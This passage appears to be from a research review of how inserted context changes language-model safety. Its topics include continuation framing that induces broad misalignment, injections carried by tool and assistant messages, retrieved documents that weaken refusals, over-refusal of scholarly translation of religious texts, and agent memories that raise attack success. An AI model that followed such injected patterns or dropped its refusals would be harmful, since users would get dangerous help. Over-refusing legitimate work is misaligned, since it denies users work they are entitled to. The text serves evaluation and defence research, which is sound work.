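Demonstrations differ from documents in several ways, so Liu and colleagues changed one feature at a time. They used one set of eight financial answers and collected 128 responses for each version of the prompt.

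| How the prompt presented the answers | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|
| Question-and-answer demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents without the introductory header | 0% |
| Question-and-answer pairs labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Question-and-answer pairs labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| Log of an assistant's answers, with a request to continue | 52.3% |
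| Documents, with a request to continue | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer format had almost no effect by itself. The same pairs had no effect once a label marked them as mistakes or as someone else's cases. The misalignment rate rose sharply when the prompt asked the model to keep to the text's pattern, style, attitude and decision rule. This is continuation framing, which presents text as behaviour to carry on rather than information to consult. With that request, documents led to more misalignment than ordinary demonstrations.

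The request might have made the model careless whatever text came before it. To check, Liu and colleagues wrote safe advice on the same subjects, with each piece within two words of the length of a matching harmful one. They then paired each kind of advice with each framing and asked the 35 unrelated questions, collecting 70 answers for each of the four combinations.

| Content of the documents | Neutral framing | Request to continue |
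|---|---|---|
| Harmful, finance | 0% | 54.3% |
| Harmful, sports | 1.4% | 54.3% |
| Safe, finance | 0% | 0% |
| Safe, sports | 0% | 0% |

Harmful content and the request each had almost no effect without the other. The size of this interaction is the effect of the request with harmful content minus its effect with safe content, which is (54.3 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 54.3 points in finance and 52.9 in sports. The model needs some harmful behaviour to follow, but a description can supply it instead of examples. A written description of a reckless persona, with no examples, produced rates of 68.8% and 42.2% on the full set of questions.

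These results fit the Bayesian explanation of in-context learning better than the implicit fine-tuning explanation. An answer under the heading "Response" is evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking, but the same words in a stranger's document are not. Implicit fine-tuning does not obviously explain why labeling the same question-and-answer pairs "negative example" should reduce their effect to zero.

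Presentation also matters in real fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) kept the content of harmful training data but changed its format, for example from advice into code, and broad misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

### Assistant messages and tool messages

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of messages, each with a role such as user, assistant or tool. A tool message carries the output of a program, such as a search. According to OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, a page of documentation for developers, an assistant message counts as the model's own earlier output. But in its 2025 Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) notes that developers can also send assistant messages that the model never wrote. That version gives neither assistant nor tool messages any authority to issue instructions. (OpenAI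 reorganised the document in October 2026, as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes.)

Liu and colleagues put the harmful answers into real multi-turn conversations, either as the assistant's earlier replies or as tool outputs. The user's last message asked a question, either neutrally or with a request to continue the earlier pattern. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.1 with three sets of answers and the 35 newer questions, which gave 105 responses per cell.

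| Model and subject | Assistant messages, neutral | Assistant messages, continue | Tool messages, neutral | Tool messages, continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok, finance | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Grok, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

Without the request, the harmful pattern had little effect on either model, whether it came from assistant messages or a tool. With the request, Gemini followed the pattern from both sources, while Grok followed it only from assistant messages. In finance, 37 of Grok's 105 answers were misaligned when the advice came from assistant messages, compared with one when it came from a tool.

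Neither difference between roles in Grok is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.094 and 0.063). The test had little chance of finding a significant difference because it treated the questions as seven related groups. With seven groups, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁷, or 0.016, and the correction for three comparisons raises that minimum to 0.047. The confidence intervals for both differences exclude zero.

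Other experiments don't show that tool messages are consistently safer. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, gave ten open-weight models the same malicious instructions in different places. In the five models marketed for tool use, attacks succeeded 53.3% of the time when the instructions were in a tool's description and 6.7% of the time when they were in its output. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, put untrusted answers in tool messages to try to protect the models grading them. Across seven models and three grading tasks, this made the models more vulnerable in 29 of 60 comparisons and less vulnerable in one. Gros and Gleave suggest that models may trust tool results because these are often a source of truth during training.

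A model may not rely on the official role markers. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes how a model can infer who is speaking either from the tokens around a message or from the message's style and meaning. Fake content combined with fake structure generally fools models. A retrieved file that contains an old chat transcript could therefore act partly like conversation history, even if the developer inserts it as a document.

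### Harmful documents in a working retrieval system

The experiments so far gave the model eight harmful answers out of eight, which would rarely happen with a real store. Liu and colleagues therefore built a store with equal numbers of harmful and safe documents on the same topics, matched for length. For each of 24 questions on finance and 24 on sports, a retriever chose eight documents. The model answered each question with those eight documents under both neutral and continuation framing. Harmful documents made up 26% of those retrieved for finance, or about two in eight, and 46% for sports.

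| Questions on the documents' own subject | Unsafe answers, neutral framing | Unsafe answers, continuation framing |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| Sports | 2.6% | 54.5% |

These are on-topic unsafe answers, not broad misalignment. They show that framing still matters when a retriever selects the documents and most of them are safe. But the experiment explicitly asked the model to follow the documents' behaviour, so it doesn't measure the risk from a template that only places documents before a question.

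Transfer to unrelated questions was weak in finance. Under continuation framing, 7 of 154 coherent answers (4.5%) were misaligned, compared with none of 220 under neutral framing, and the difference was not significant after correction. Another 102 answers under continuation framing were too incoherent to count. In sports, 11 of 22 coherent answers (50%) were misaligned, but the confidence interval is wide, from 12.5% to 70.8%. The evidence for broad transfer through retrieval is therefore limited, although the sports result is a reason not to dismiss it.

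Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuned models, which were more likely to give harmful answers to questions that the original model represented as similar to the harmful training data. If context works the same way, a retriever that matches documents to questions would tend to supply harmful documents for the questions they affect most.

### A warning in the system prompt

Liu and colleagues then tested whether a system message could stop Gemini from following the harmful pattern. In one attack, the user's message told the model to continue the pattern, and another attack added a fake claim of authority. Each pair of tests used the same user message, but only the second test included a system message, which told the model to treat the inserted block as untrusted evidence.

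Without the system message, the two attacks produced broad misalignment rates of 53.3% and 40.0% in finance and 49.5% and 56.2% in sports. With it, none of the 105 answers in each of the four conditions was misaligned, though the true rate could still be up to about 3.5%. In a separate check, the model correctly copied a code from the untrusted block in all 64 cases, so the system message's warning did not make it ignore the material.

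This result covers fixed attacks on a single model. Liu and colleagues did not test attacks optimised against the warning, attacks spread over several turns, or an attacker who could change the system message. The warning also both labelled the text as evidence and gave that label a higher priority than the user's request, so the experiment doesn't show which of these was responsible.

Optimised attacks could make a large difference. Gros and Gleave used automated search to find text that made a model mark a worthless answer to a maths problem as correct. A warning in the system message reduced the attack's success rate from 43% to 2% on GPT-5.4, but only from 57% to 52% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Their task was different, but the result shows that a similar warning can work well on one model and barely at all on another.

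### Models and prompts that showed little or no effect

Most of the models Liu and colleagues tried showed no substantial gap between demonstrations and documents. The researchers first screened the commercial models on 16 questions with two answers each, then gave some of them the full 64.

| Model | Subject | Demonstrations | Documents | Answers per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Finance | 40.6% | 0% | 32 |
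| Grok 4.1 | Finance | 10.9% | 0% | 128 |
| Grok 4.1 | False beliefs | 12.5% | 0% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Finance | 1.6% | 0.8% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | False beliefs | 6.2% | 0% | 128 |
| GPT-5.5 | Finance and false beliefs | 0% | 0% | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Finance and false beliefs | 0% | 0% | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 | Finance and false beliefs | 0% | 0% | 32 |

The zeros for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 rule out an effect as large as Gemini's, but not a small one. A model that gave misaligned answers 6.2% of the time, as Kimi did on false beliefs, would have about a 13% chance of giving none in 32 independent answers. Opus 4.8 was also the judge, so it graded its own answers. Even so, these results don't suggest that GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 is vulnerable to ordinary demonstrations of this kind.

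Open-weight models from the Qwen and Mistral families also showed no consistent gap between demonstrations and documents, even with 128 examples. Most refused or became incoherent. The highest rate was 9.6%, for Qwen3-32B with 128 sports demonstrations, compared with 7.7% for documents.

In Gemini, more financial examples weakened the effect. Among coherent answers, the rate was about 40% with two, four or eight examples, 27.4% with 16 and 7.8% with 64, as refusals became more common. This is the opposite of many-shot jailbreaking, in which a larger number of harmful examples generally increases compliance. The rate for false beliefs was 14.3% with eight examples and 12.7% with 64, but it did not fall steadily.

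The researchers used only one set of examples for this test, so they couldn't separate the effect of the number of examples from the effects of prompt length or the particular examples added. Still, a developer who tested Gemini only with very long prompts could miss a problem that was strongest with two to eight examples, a number that a retrieval system might insert.

### Is this ordinary instruction following?

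When a user asks a model to continue the attitude and decision rule in earlier advice, a model that follows instructions will give reckless answers after reckless advice and safe answers after safe advice. Liu and colleagues accept that general instruction following predicts the interaction they found. This weakens the case for a special mechanism in every experiment that used an explicit request, including those with retrieval and message roles.

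The objection explains less of the main comparison, because the plain demonstrations included no request to imitate them. Gemini had to infer both that it should continue the pattern and that the pattern extended from investment tips to advice about loneliness. Eight examples followed by an empty answer slot can reasonably be described as an instruction, since people use examples to specify tasks. But that description applies to all in-context learning, so it doesn't explain why Gemini extended the pattern so far while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did not.

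Measurements inside a model have not settled the question. Liu and colleagues found a direction in the internal activity of gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, that tracked the combination of harmful content and continuation framing. When they pushed the model's activity along that direction, its behaviour did not change as expected if the direction were the cause.

For someone assessing a product, the harm is the same under either description. The instruction-following account is still useful because it implies that a clear instruction with higher priority should override the examples. The system-prompt control is consistent with this, at least for fixed attacks on Gemini.

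### Testing text in the form the product uses

A test that treats all inserted text alike can misestimate risk. Gemini's average rate was 0.6% when the prompt presented eight answers as documents and 30.6% when it presented the same answers as demonstrations. The context c in the formula for deployed risk must therefore include both the words and how the prompt presents them. A tester who measures only documents can't use the result for a feature that inserts items from the same store as examples.

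Models may also rank differently when tested with documents than with demonstrations. With documents, Gemini, Grok, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 all had finance rates at or close to zero, so a buyer would have seen no difference between them. With demonstrations, Gemini's rate differed clearly from the other three. Based on the role experiment, a test that uses assistant messages would also overstate Grok's risk in a product that delivers the same material through tools.

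The low rates for documents apply to harmless questions, so they do not contradict An and colleagues' finding that Wikipedia paragraphs made Llama-3-8B more likely to answer harmful requests. A document may weaken refusal without giving the model a reckless attitude to copy.

An evaluator should therefore keep the product's complete template, including the message roles, the labels around inserted text and the system message. Small additions also need testing, because a line that tells the model to answer in the style of the retrieved cases could lead it to imitate the documents instead of consulting them.

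Copying the roles is harder when the product replays an assistant's past work, because a model may recognise that it did not write the messages. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted assistant turns that described seriously harmful actions. When asked afterwards whether it had written them, Claude Opus 4.5 answered no in 88% of cases. Models rarely mentioned this unprompted, but in tests on harmless preferences they sometimes returned to their usual answer without identifying the inserted text as foreign. Hidden formatting tags also affected whether models recognised text as their own. A good result with forged history may therefore not hold for a product whose history the model wrote, so evaluators should use the model's own past outputs where they can.

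## How ordinary retrieved documents change refusal and harmful answers

Most retrieval systems insert ordinary reference text, such as encyclopedia paragraphs, manuals and web pages, rather than reckless advice or examples to copy. Llama-3-8B's sharp rise in unsafe responses occurred when it was given this kind of ordinary text. An and colleagues tested ten other models in the same way and then looked for the cause of the change.

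### Eleven models with five Wikipedia paragraphs

Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe when given retrieved documents. The exceptions were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma-7B and Zephyr. Zephyr had so little safety training left that it gave unsafe answers to more than a third of the questions even without documents.

An and colleagues checked whether harmful text in Wikipedia could explain the harmful answers. They had two models look for an unsafe answer to the question in each set of five paragraphs, then corrected false alarms by hand. 94.7% of the sets contained no such answer. Most of the other 5.3% concerned malware, where an article about a famous virus can help someone who wants to write one.

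| Model | Unsafe responses, no documents | Documents without a harmful answer | Documents with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
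| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Harmful documents had the larger effect per question, but they were rare. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate breaks down as

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

so more than four fifths of its unsafe responses came from document sets without a harmful answer. The proportions depend on the store. If half of the sets had contained harmful answers and the two conditional rates had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been 19.7%.

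The last two columns also cover different questions. Malware was one of Llama-3-8B's weakest categories even without documents, so part of the gap between 7.9% and 31.5% may come from the questions rather than the accompanying text.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe responses that followed safe documents and saw two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use. For example, it turned a paragraph about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on escaping a chase, and an article on countering climate change denial into a speech promoting denial. In other cases the model added harmful details from its own training, although the prompt told it to use only the documents and it had withheld those details when given no documents.

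Even a single retrieved document noticeably changed the results, and adding more generally made unsafe responses more likely.

### Why Gemma looked safe

Gemma-7B's high safety ranking with documents was misleading. To test whether the models were using the documents, An and colleagues asked 445 harmless questions whose answers appeared in the retrieved paragraphs. Gemma answered 42.5% of them correctly and declined 22.2%, often wrongly concluding that the paragraphs contained nothing relevant. The other ten models answered between 63.6% and 77.8% correctly and declined at most 4.7%.

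Gemma therefore had a low rate of unsafe responses partly because it missed relevant information in the documents. A model that overlooks the answer to a harmless question will also overlook material it could misuse. By contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy of the eleven models and still gave few unsafe responses. A refusal rate measured with documents is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports accuracy on harmless questions from the same document store.

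### Agents that search Wikipedia or the web

An and colleagues always gave their models documents, but in many products the model decides whether to search and what to search for. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models alone, as agents with access to Wikipedia, and as agents that could search the open web. Two of the tests used harmful requests: the 200 harmful prompts that accompany XSTest's harmless ones, and SafeArena's 250 harmful tasks for web agents.

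They also gave the agent a two-part safety prompt, with instructions to consider ethical and legal concerns before writing a search query and to check its answer before giving it. The table gives refusal rates for two of the models, with both agents built in the same software. The 95% margins of error range from 2 to 10 percentage points.

| Model and test | Alone | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, safety prompt | Web | Web, safety prompt |
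|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, XSTest | 98% | 79% | 83% | 78% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 4B, SafeArena | 88% | 63% | 79% | 61% | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini, XSTest | 96% | 85% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini, SafeArena | 75% | 68% | 70% | 57% | 73% |

The safety prompt usually recovered some of the lost refusals. With web search, it brought GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate almost back to its original level. But with Wikipedia, the same model refused less often on XSTest when given the safety prompt than without it.

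Yu and colleagues describe a decline that grows as access broadens from Wikipedia to the web. These figures give much stronger evidence for a drop when retrieval is added than for a further drop from Wikipedia to the web, which is clear in only one of the four rows.

Harm also increased less than refusals fell. With documents from Wikipedia, Gemma's refusal rate on XSTest fell by 19 percentage points, while its average safety score fell from 4.93 to 4.51 on a scale from 1 to 5. The average would have fallen by nearly 0.8 if every additional answer had received the lowest score, so some of the new answers were evidently harmless or close to it.

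The effect was considerably smaller in the largest Gemma 3 model than in the smallest. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, refused 99% of the XSTest prompts on their own and 68% with Wikipedia. The largest, with 27 billion, refused 100% and 94%. On SafeArena, the gap shrank from 58 points in the smallest model to 21 in the largest. A gap remains at every size, as Yu and colleagues emphasise, but the trend gives some reason to expect smaller effects in larger models.

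### The same question with and without the answer

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) held the question constant while changing what the documents contained, which neither of the studies above did. It used 346 harmful questions, each paired with a Wikipedia article that could help answer it. Every question appeared in four conditions: without documents, with the article that held the answer, with articles on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random articles on safe subjects such as gardening. The benchmark did not use a retriever, so a poor search could not make a model look safe.

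They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often responses contained the specific harmful information requested.

| Model | No documents | Answer present | Same topic, no answer | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
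| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

A response can contain the expected information without being judged harmful, so the researchers also had three safety classifiers label every response. The classifiers often disagreed on individual responses, but by majority vote, all five models were again least safe when the answer was present and safest with random articles.

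With articles on the same topic, only Qwen became clearly more harmful. The rate of harmful responses from Gemma, Llama and Ministral returned to roughly its level without documents or fell below it, while Phi's rose slightly but remained very low. Qwen's accuracy rose only from 15.9% to 17.3%, so much of its additional harmful content was probably not the specific fact the question asked for. In one published example, Qwen said that the documents lacked details on how to disperse a chemical agent, then offered its own list of considerations. With random articles, it stopped after the first statement.

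All five models could read documents well, correctly answering between 82% and 92% of harmless questions from another benchmark when the answer was present. Gemma 3 12B scored 90.1%, compared with 42.5% for the older Gemma-7B on An and colleagues' questions. When an article contained the harmful information, Gemma 3 12B supplied it three quarters of the time. The two Gemma models differ in much besides reading ability, but the newer one's results show that the older one's score was a poor guide to the family.

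### Refusing a request and lacking the answer

The low rates with random articles need careful interpretation, since a model may decline because the request is harmful or because the documents don't contain the answer. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked Phi-4 about a way of causing fatal car accidents without giving it documents, it called the request inappropriate. When they included articles about gardening, it replied that the documents had no information on the subject. Both responses would raise a refusal rate, but only the first shows that the model declined because the request was harmful.

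The models generally declined for lack of information more often as the documents became less relevant. The prompt's instruction to use only the documents provided made this more likely.

Declining for lack of an answer protects users only while the document store lacks the information. Suppose two models each decline 90% of harmful requests. The first declines 85% because they are harmful and 5% because it lacks an answer, while the second declines 20% and 70% for those reasons. If the company then adds documents that contain the answers, the second model's rate could fall from 90% to about 20% without any change to the model. An evaluator who records the two reasons separately can see this risk in advance.

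Newer models may also be less likely to abstain when a search fails. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that could return an explained refusal instead of results. On unanswerable questions, this more than tripled how often Qwen3 8B and 32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory. Developers therefore can't assume that an empty or irrelevant search result will stop a model from answering. The questions were not harmful requests, so the result doesn't imply that Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 would give dangerous answers.

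### Information, topic, length or instruction

Adding documents to a prompt gives the model more information, puts more text about a dangerous topic in the prompt, makes the prompt longer, and usually comes with an instruction to work from the documents. The studies support some of these explanations more than others.

The explanation with the strongest support is that retrieved documents supply the harmful information. For the same question, harmful information appeared in responses three to about six and a half times as often when the model was given the article containing the answer. But this can't explain An and colleagues' results, where most of the unsafe responses followed documents without a harmful answer.

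The documents' topic is a more likely explanation, and Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested it directly in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*. They paired 320 harmful requests from HarmBench with 1,405 real web pages and labelled each page by how far it opposed or enabled the request. They then told eight open models to open the page and carry out the request based on its content. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

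The average score was 1.80 without a page, 1.72 with an unrelated page and 2.66 with a page on the topic of the request. Even pages that warned against the behaviour raised the average to 2.25. In one case, Qwen 2.5 14B wrote a bomb threat it had previously refused to write after it was given a page of evacuation instructions for fire wardens. The harmful details in such responses were often absent from the page, which fits An and colleagues' observation that models add harmful knowledge of their own once they start to answer. Refusals returned when the researchers masked the words specific to the topic.

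The effect of topic varied widely between models, with a similar pattern in both experiments that isolated it. Warning pages raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 1.97 to 2.90 but left Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B almost unchanged. Llama's score in this web-page test may be too low, because nearly half of its responses contained only a call to the page-opening tool. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the same Qwen model was the one that became clearly more harmful with on-topic articles, while the same Gemma and Llama models did not get worse. Among commercial models, warning pages raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 0.61 points but added less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model.

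Different test questions are a likely reason that safe documents made most of An and colleagues' models less safe but only one of the five in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. An and colleagues included open-ended requests, such as writing a guide or a speech, and requests for legal and financial advice. Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded both kinds and asked for specific information. A model can use a related article to write a speech, but if it sticks to the documents, it can't name a chemical ingredient they leave out. HarmBench also contains many open-ended requests, and Nawal and colleagues' results with it are closer to An and colleagues'. No experiment has varied the type of request while keeping the models and documents the same.

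There is little evidence that length alone makes models less safe at these prompt sizes. Random articles made all five models safer, and unrelated web pages barely changed the average score. But the conditions in *RAG-Safety-Bench* differed in length. In one published record, the article containing the answer had about 9,000 characters, the on-topic articles 34,000 and the random ones 8,000. The experiment therefore shows that a few thousand characters of unrelated text do no harm, and that a longer prompt can be much safer than a shorter one that contains the answer. These results don't apply to the very long prompts in which Kim and colleagues found that filler weakened refusal.

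The instruction is harder to rule out. Yu and colleagues suggest that a prompt about searching and summarising leads the model to treat its job as combining information rather than judging whether to help. In their tests, one retrieved document caused most of the drop in Llama 3.2 3B's refusals, and retrieving many more over several searches added little. This would be expected if the change of task mattered more than the amount of text.

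Listing tools in the prompt can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 99.8% of a set of harmful requests in ordinary conversation, 88.9% when the system prompt listed tools it could use, and 82.6% when the prompt also told it to call them.

The timing of the search had a smaller effect. Nawal and colleagues had their models open the same pages either in response to the harmful request or one turn earlier, in response to a harmless one. Opening the pages earlier lowered the average harm score from 2.66 to 2.44. They suspect that a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has started to act on it.

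But an instruction to use documents can't be enough to increase harm, because the tests with unrelated documents also included it and harm did not increase. The instruction seems to matter when combined with relevant text, just as the request to continue a pattern mattered only when combined with harmful advice. An and colleagues tried two instructions and got nearly the same results, but both told the model to use the documents. A direct test would give a model the same relevant documents under several instructions, including one that lets it ignore them.

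The effect of relevance is difficult for developers to avoid, because retrievers are meant to find relevant documents. Shortening the documents does not eliminate the problem. When Nawal and colleagues replaced full pages with summaries, the average harm score was still 0.58 points higher than without retrieval, and when they supplied only the passages that best matched the request, it was 0.88 points higher.

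### When retrieved text makes a model refuse harmless requests

Documents can also cause over-refusal. For example, a model may decline a historian's request to translate an account of a battle because the account is violent. *COVER* (Sullutrone, Vigliermo and colleagues, 2025) studied this using English versions of the Hadith and the Talmud, two religious collections that often mention war, punishment and sex but serve scholarly purposes. It tested 13 models on eight tasks, using only prompts in which Llama Guard 3 had flagged at least one passage as unsafe.

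Over-refusal varied widely by task. Question answering averaged 12% among the models that refused often enough to analyse, while some combinations of model, prompt and task reached 100%. Translation had some of the highest rates. With a system prompt that stressed ethics, GPT-4o-mini refused 78% of requests to translate passages from the Hadith.

The effect of the system prompt was unpredictable. The ethical prompt raised Llama 3's refusal rate on keyword-extraction requests from zero to 100%. Phi-4, by contrast, refused almost 60% of Hadith translations without a system prompt and none with one.

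These rates overstate how often a user would get a refusal. The researchers generated five responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as refused if any response was a refusal. If the five were independent, a refusal rate of 2.5% per response would produce a rate of 12% per prompt. The flagged passages also make the prompts unrepresentative of ordinary use.

Over-refusal generally fell as the number of retrieved passages rose from 1 to 20, perhaps because safe passages diluted the flagged ones. But larger sets are more likely to include a flagged passage, and the number of Hadith prompts with at least one grew from 60 to 1,556. A system that retrieves more passages could therefore refuse a smaller share of prompts with flagged passages but more prompts overall.

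Refusals increase when the extra passages are harmful. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked models harmless questions alongside sets of three, five or seven passages, mixing harmless and harmful ones. Llama 3.1 8B declined 53.4% of the questions and Qwen 1.5 7B declined 4.7%. With the mixture held constant, increasing the number of passages from three to seven raised a Llama 3 model's refusal rate by 20 to 25 percentage points.

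Some of these responses may reflect missing information rather than caution. The prompt told the models to use only the passages, and in some sets every passage was harmful, which could leave a harmless question without an answer. The judge counted a response as an indirect refusal if it said the question could not be answered. The same problem can affect refusal scores on harmful questions.

Llama 3.1 8B, which was tested in both bodies of work, supplied harmful information in 41.3% of cases when a Wikipedia article contained it, and refused about half of the harmless questions that came with contaminated passages. Retrieval can therefore make the same model more likely to answer harmful requests and more likely to refuse harmless ones. A developer who tests only harmful requests can miss the second effect.

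### What carries over from a test without documents

For most of these models, the level of risk measured without retrieved documents does not hold when documents are added. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to about 1.0% when its results with safe and harmful documents are combined. A buyer might ignore that difference, but it would matter to a developer that had promised to stay below 0.5%. There is also no standard correction, because adding the same five paragraphs per question multiplied one model's rate by thirty and left another's roughly the same.

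Models keep only a rough safety ranking when documents are added. The least safe of An and colleagues' models kept their places, and Phi-4 was the safest model in *RAG-Safety-Bench* both with and without documents. The order between the extremes is unreliable. Qwen 2.5 7B was third safest of five without documents and the least safe with answer-bearing or on-topic articles. The rank correlation between no retrieval and on-topic pages is only about 0.47 in Nawal and colleagues' scores, compared with 0.83 for An and colleagues' models. Gemma 3 12B moved from the worst of eight to third best. Several of the eight scored almost the same without a page, so part of this reshuffling is noise, but scores that close are also a poor basis for choosing a model.

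Many of the questions that drew unsafe responses without documents also drew them with documents, so a known weakness is likely to persist. But a category that looks safe without documents may become unsafe when they are added. Models given identical documents also changed in different categories, so an evaluator can't predict the new weak points from the document store alone. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the largest increases in unsafe responses with articles that contained the answer were mostly in technical subjects such as explosives, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Ministral and Qwen also became more willing to answer questions about suicide and self-harm, while the other three models remained relatively safe there.

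The sizes of these changes are specific to the models tested. An and colleagues' models date from 2024 or earlier, most of Yu and colleagues' had 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the largest in *RAG-Safety-Bench* had 14 billion. The small effects in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o4-mini and the largest Gemma 3 model suggest that the leading models of late 2026 may change less, but none of these experiments included them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because sending them the benchmark's questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. They asked researchers with internal access to run the test and publish the results.

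## When agents retrieve records of their own past tasks

Unlike an encyclopedia, an agent's experience memory grows with use, because the software builds it from the agent's own work. When the agent finishes a task, it has a trajectory (the record of what it saw and did) and some feedback, such as whether the attempt succeeded. The software condenses these into a short item, for example a workflow or a lesson, and stores it. When a new task arrives, a retriever adds the most relevant items to the prompt. The model's parameters never change, so if the agent treats the same task differently a month later, the cause is either the memory or chance.

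The formula for deployed risk therefore needs a time:

R_t = E_q E_{c∼P_t(c|q)}[h(q, c)]

P_t(c|q) is the probability that the agent retrieves context c for query q after t tasks. A test with an empty memory measures R_0, the risk on the first day of use. That measurement stays accurate after the first day only if the stored items don't affect safety.

### Harmless memories and harmful requests

Zhao and colleagues used two published frameworks to build agents' memories from harmless tasks only, then gave the agents harmful tasks. Agent Workflow Memory extracts workflows from a fixed set of past tasks and then freezes the memory. The framework in *ReasoningBank* (2025) keeps adding to the memory during use and extracts lessons from both successes and failures.

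The agents built their frozen memories from 812 tasks on simulated websites and 269 chores in a simulated home. At each step of a new task, the agent retrieved the top three items from its memory. The harmful tests were 100 browser tasks, such as fraud, from BrowserART; the 657 web cases from Agent-SafetyBench; and 269 hazardous household instructions from SafeAgentBench. The table gives attack success rates without and with the memory.

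| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% → 76.0% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
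| Qwen3-14B | 62.0% → 73.0% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

All 21 rates rose. Some of the changes are small (Claude's on BrowserART is six tasks out of 100), but chance would not explain a rise for every model on every test. Although the rates themselves did not transfer, the models' ranking did fairly well. On BrowserART, the seven models stayed in the same order, except that two were no longer tied.

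### A bias towards acting

Records of harmless tasks can make an agent more dangerous. To find out why, three annotators read cases in which the agent had behaved safely without memory but unsafely with it, and assigned each a main cause. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, 45% of the cases involved a retrieved action that was harmless in its original setting but risky in the new one. In another 50%, the memory held only generic advice on completing tasks.

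One household agent was told to turn on a candle and put it in a cabinet. It retrieved three lessons: activate the key components first, locate objects and move them in a logical order, and break the task into steps. None of them concerns fire. The agent cited all three and planned to light the candle and put it in the cabinet. Zhao and colleagues call this execution bias. Lessons drawn from completed tasks describe how to proceed but almost never when to stop.

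In the remaining cases, the memory mainly helped the agent produce output in the right format, so it could complete a task it had previously tried and failed to do. This accounted for 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model. Part of the rise in attack success in the household test therefore reflects greater ability rather than less caution. This may also be why Qwen3-8B, the worst model on BrowserART, looked like the safest in the household test.

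In the household test, Qwen3-14B was consistently less safe when it retrieved seven or nine items than when it retrieved one or three, even though every item was harmless.

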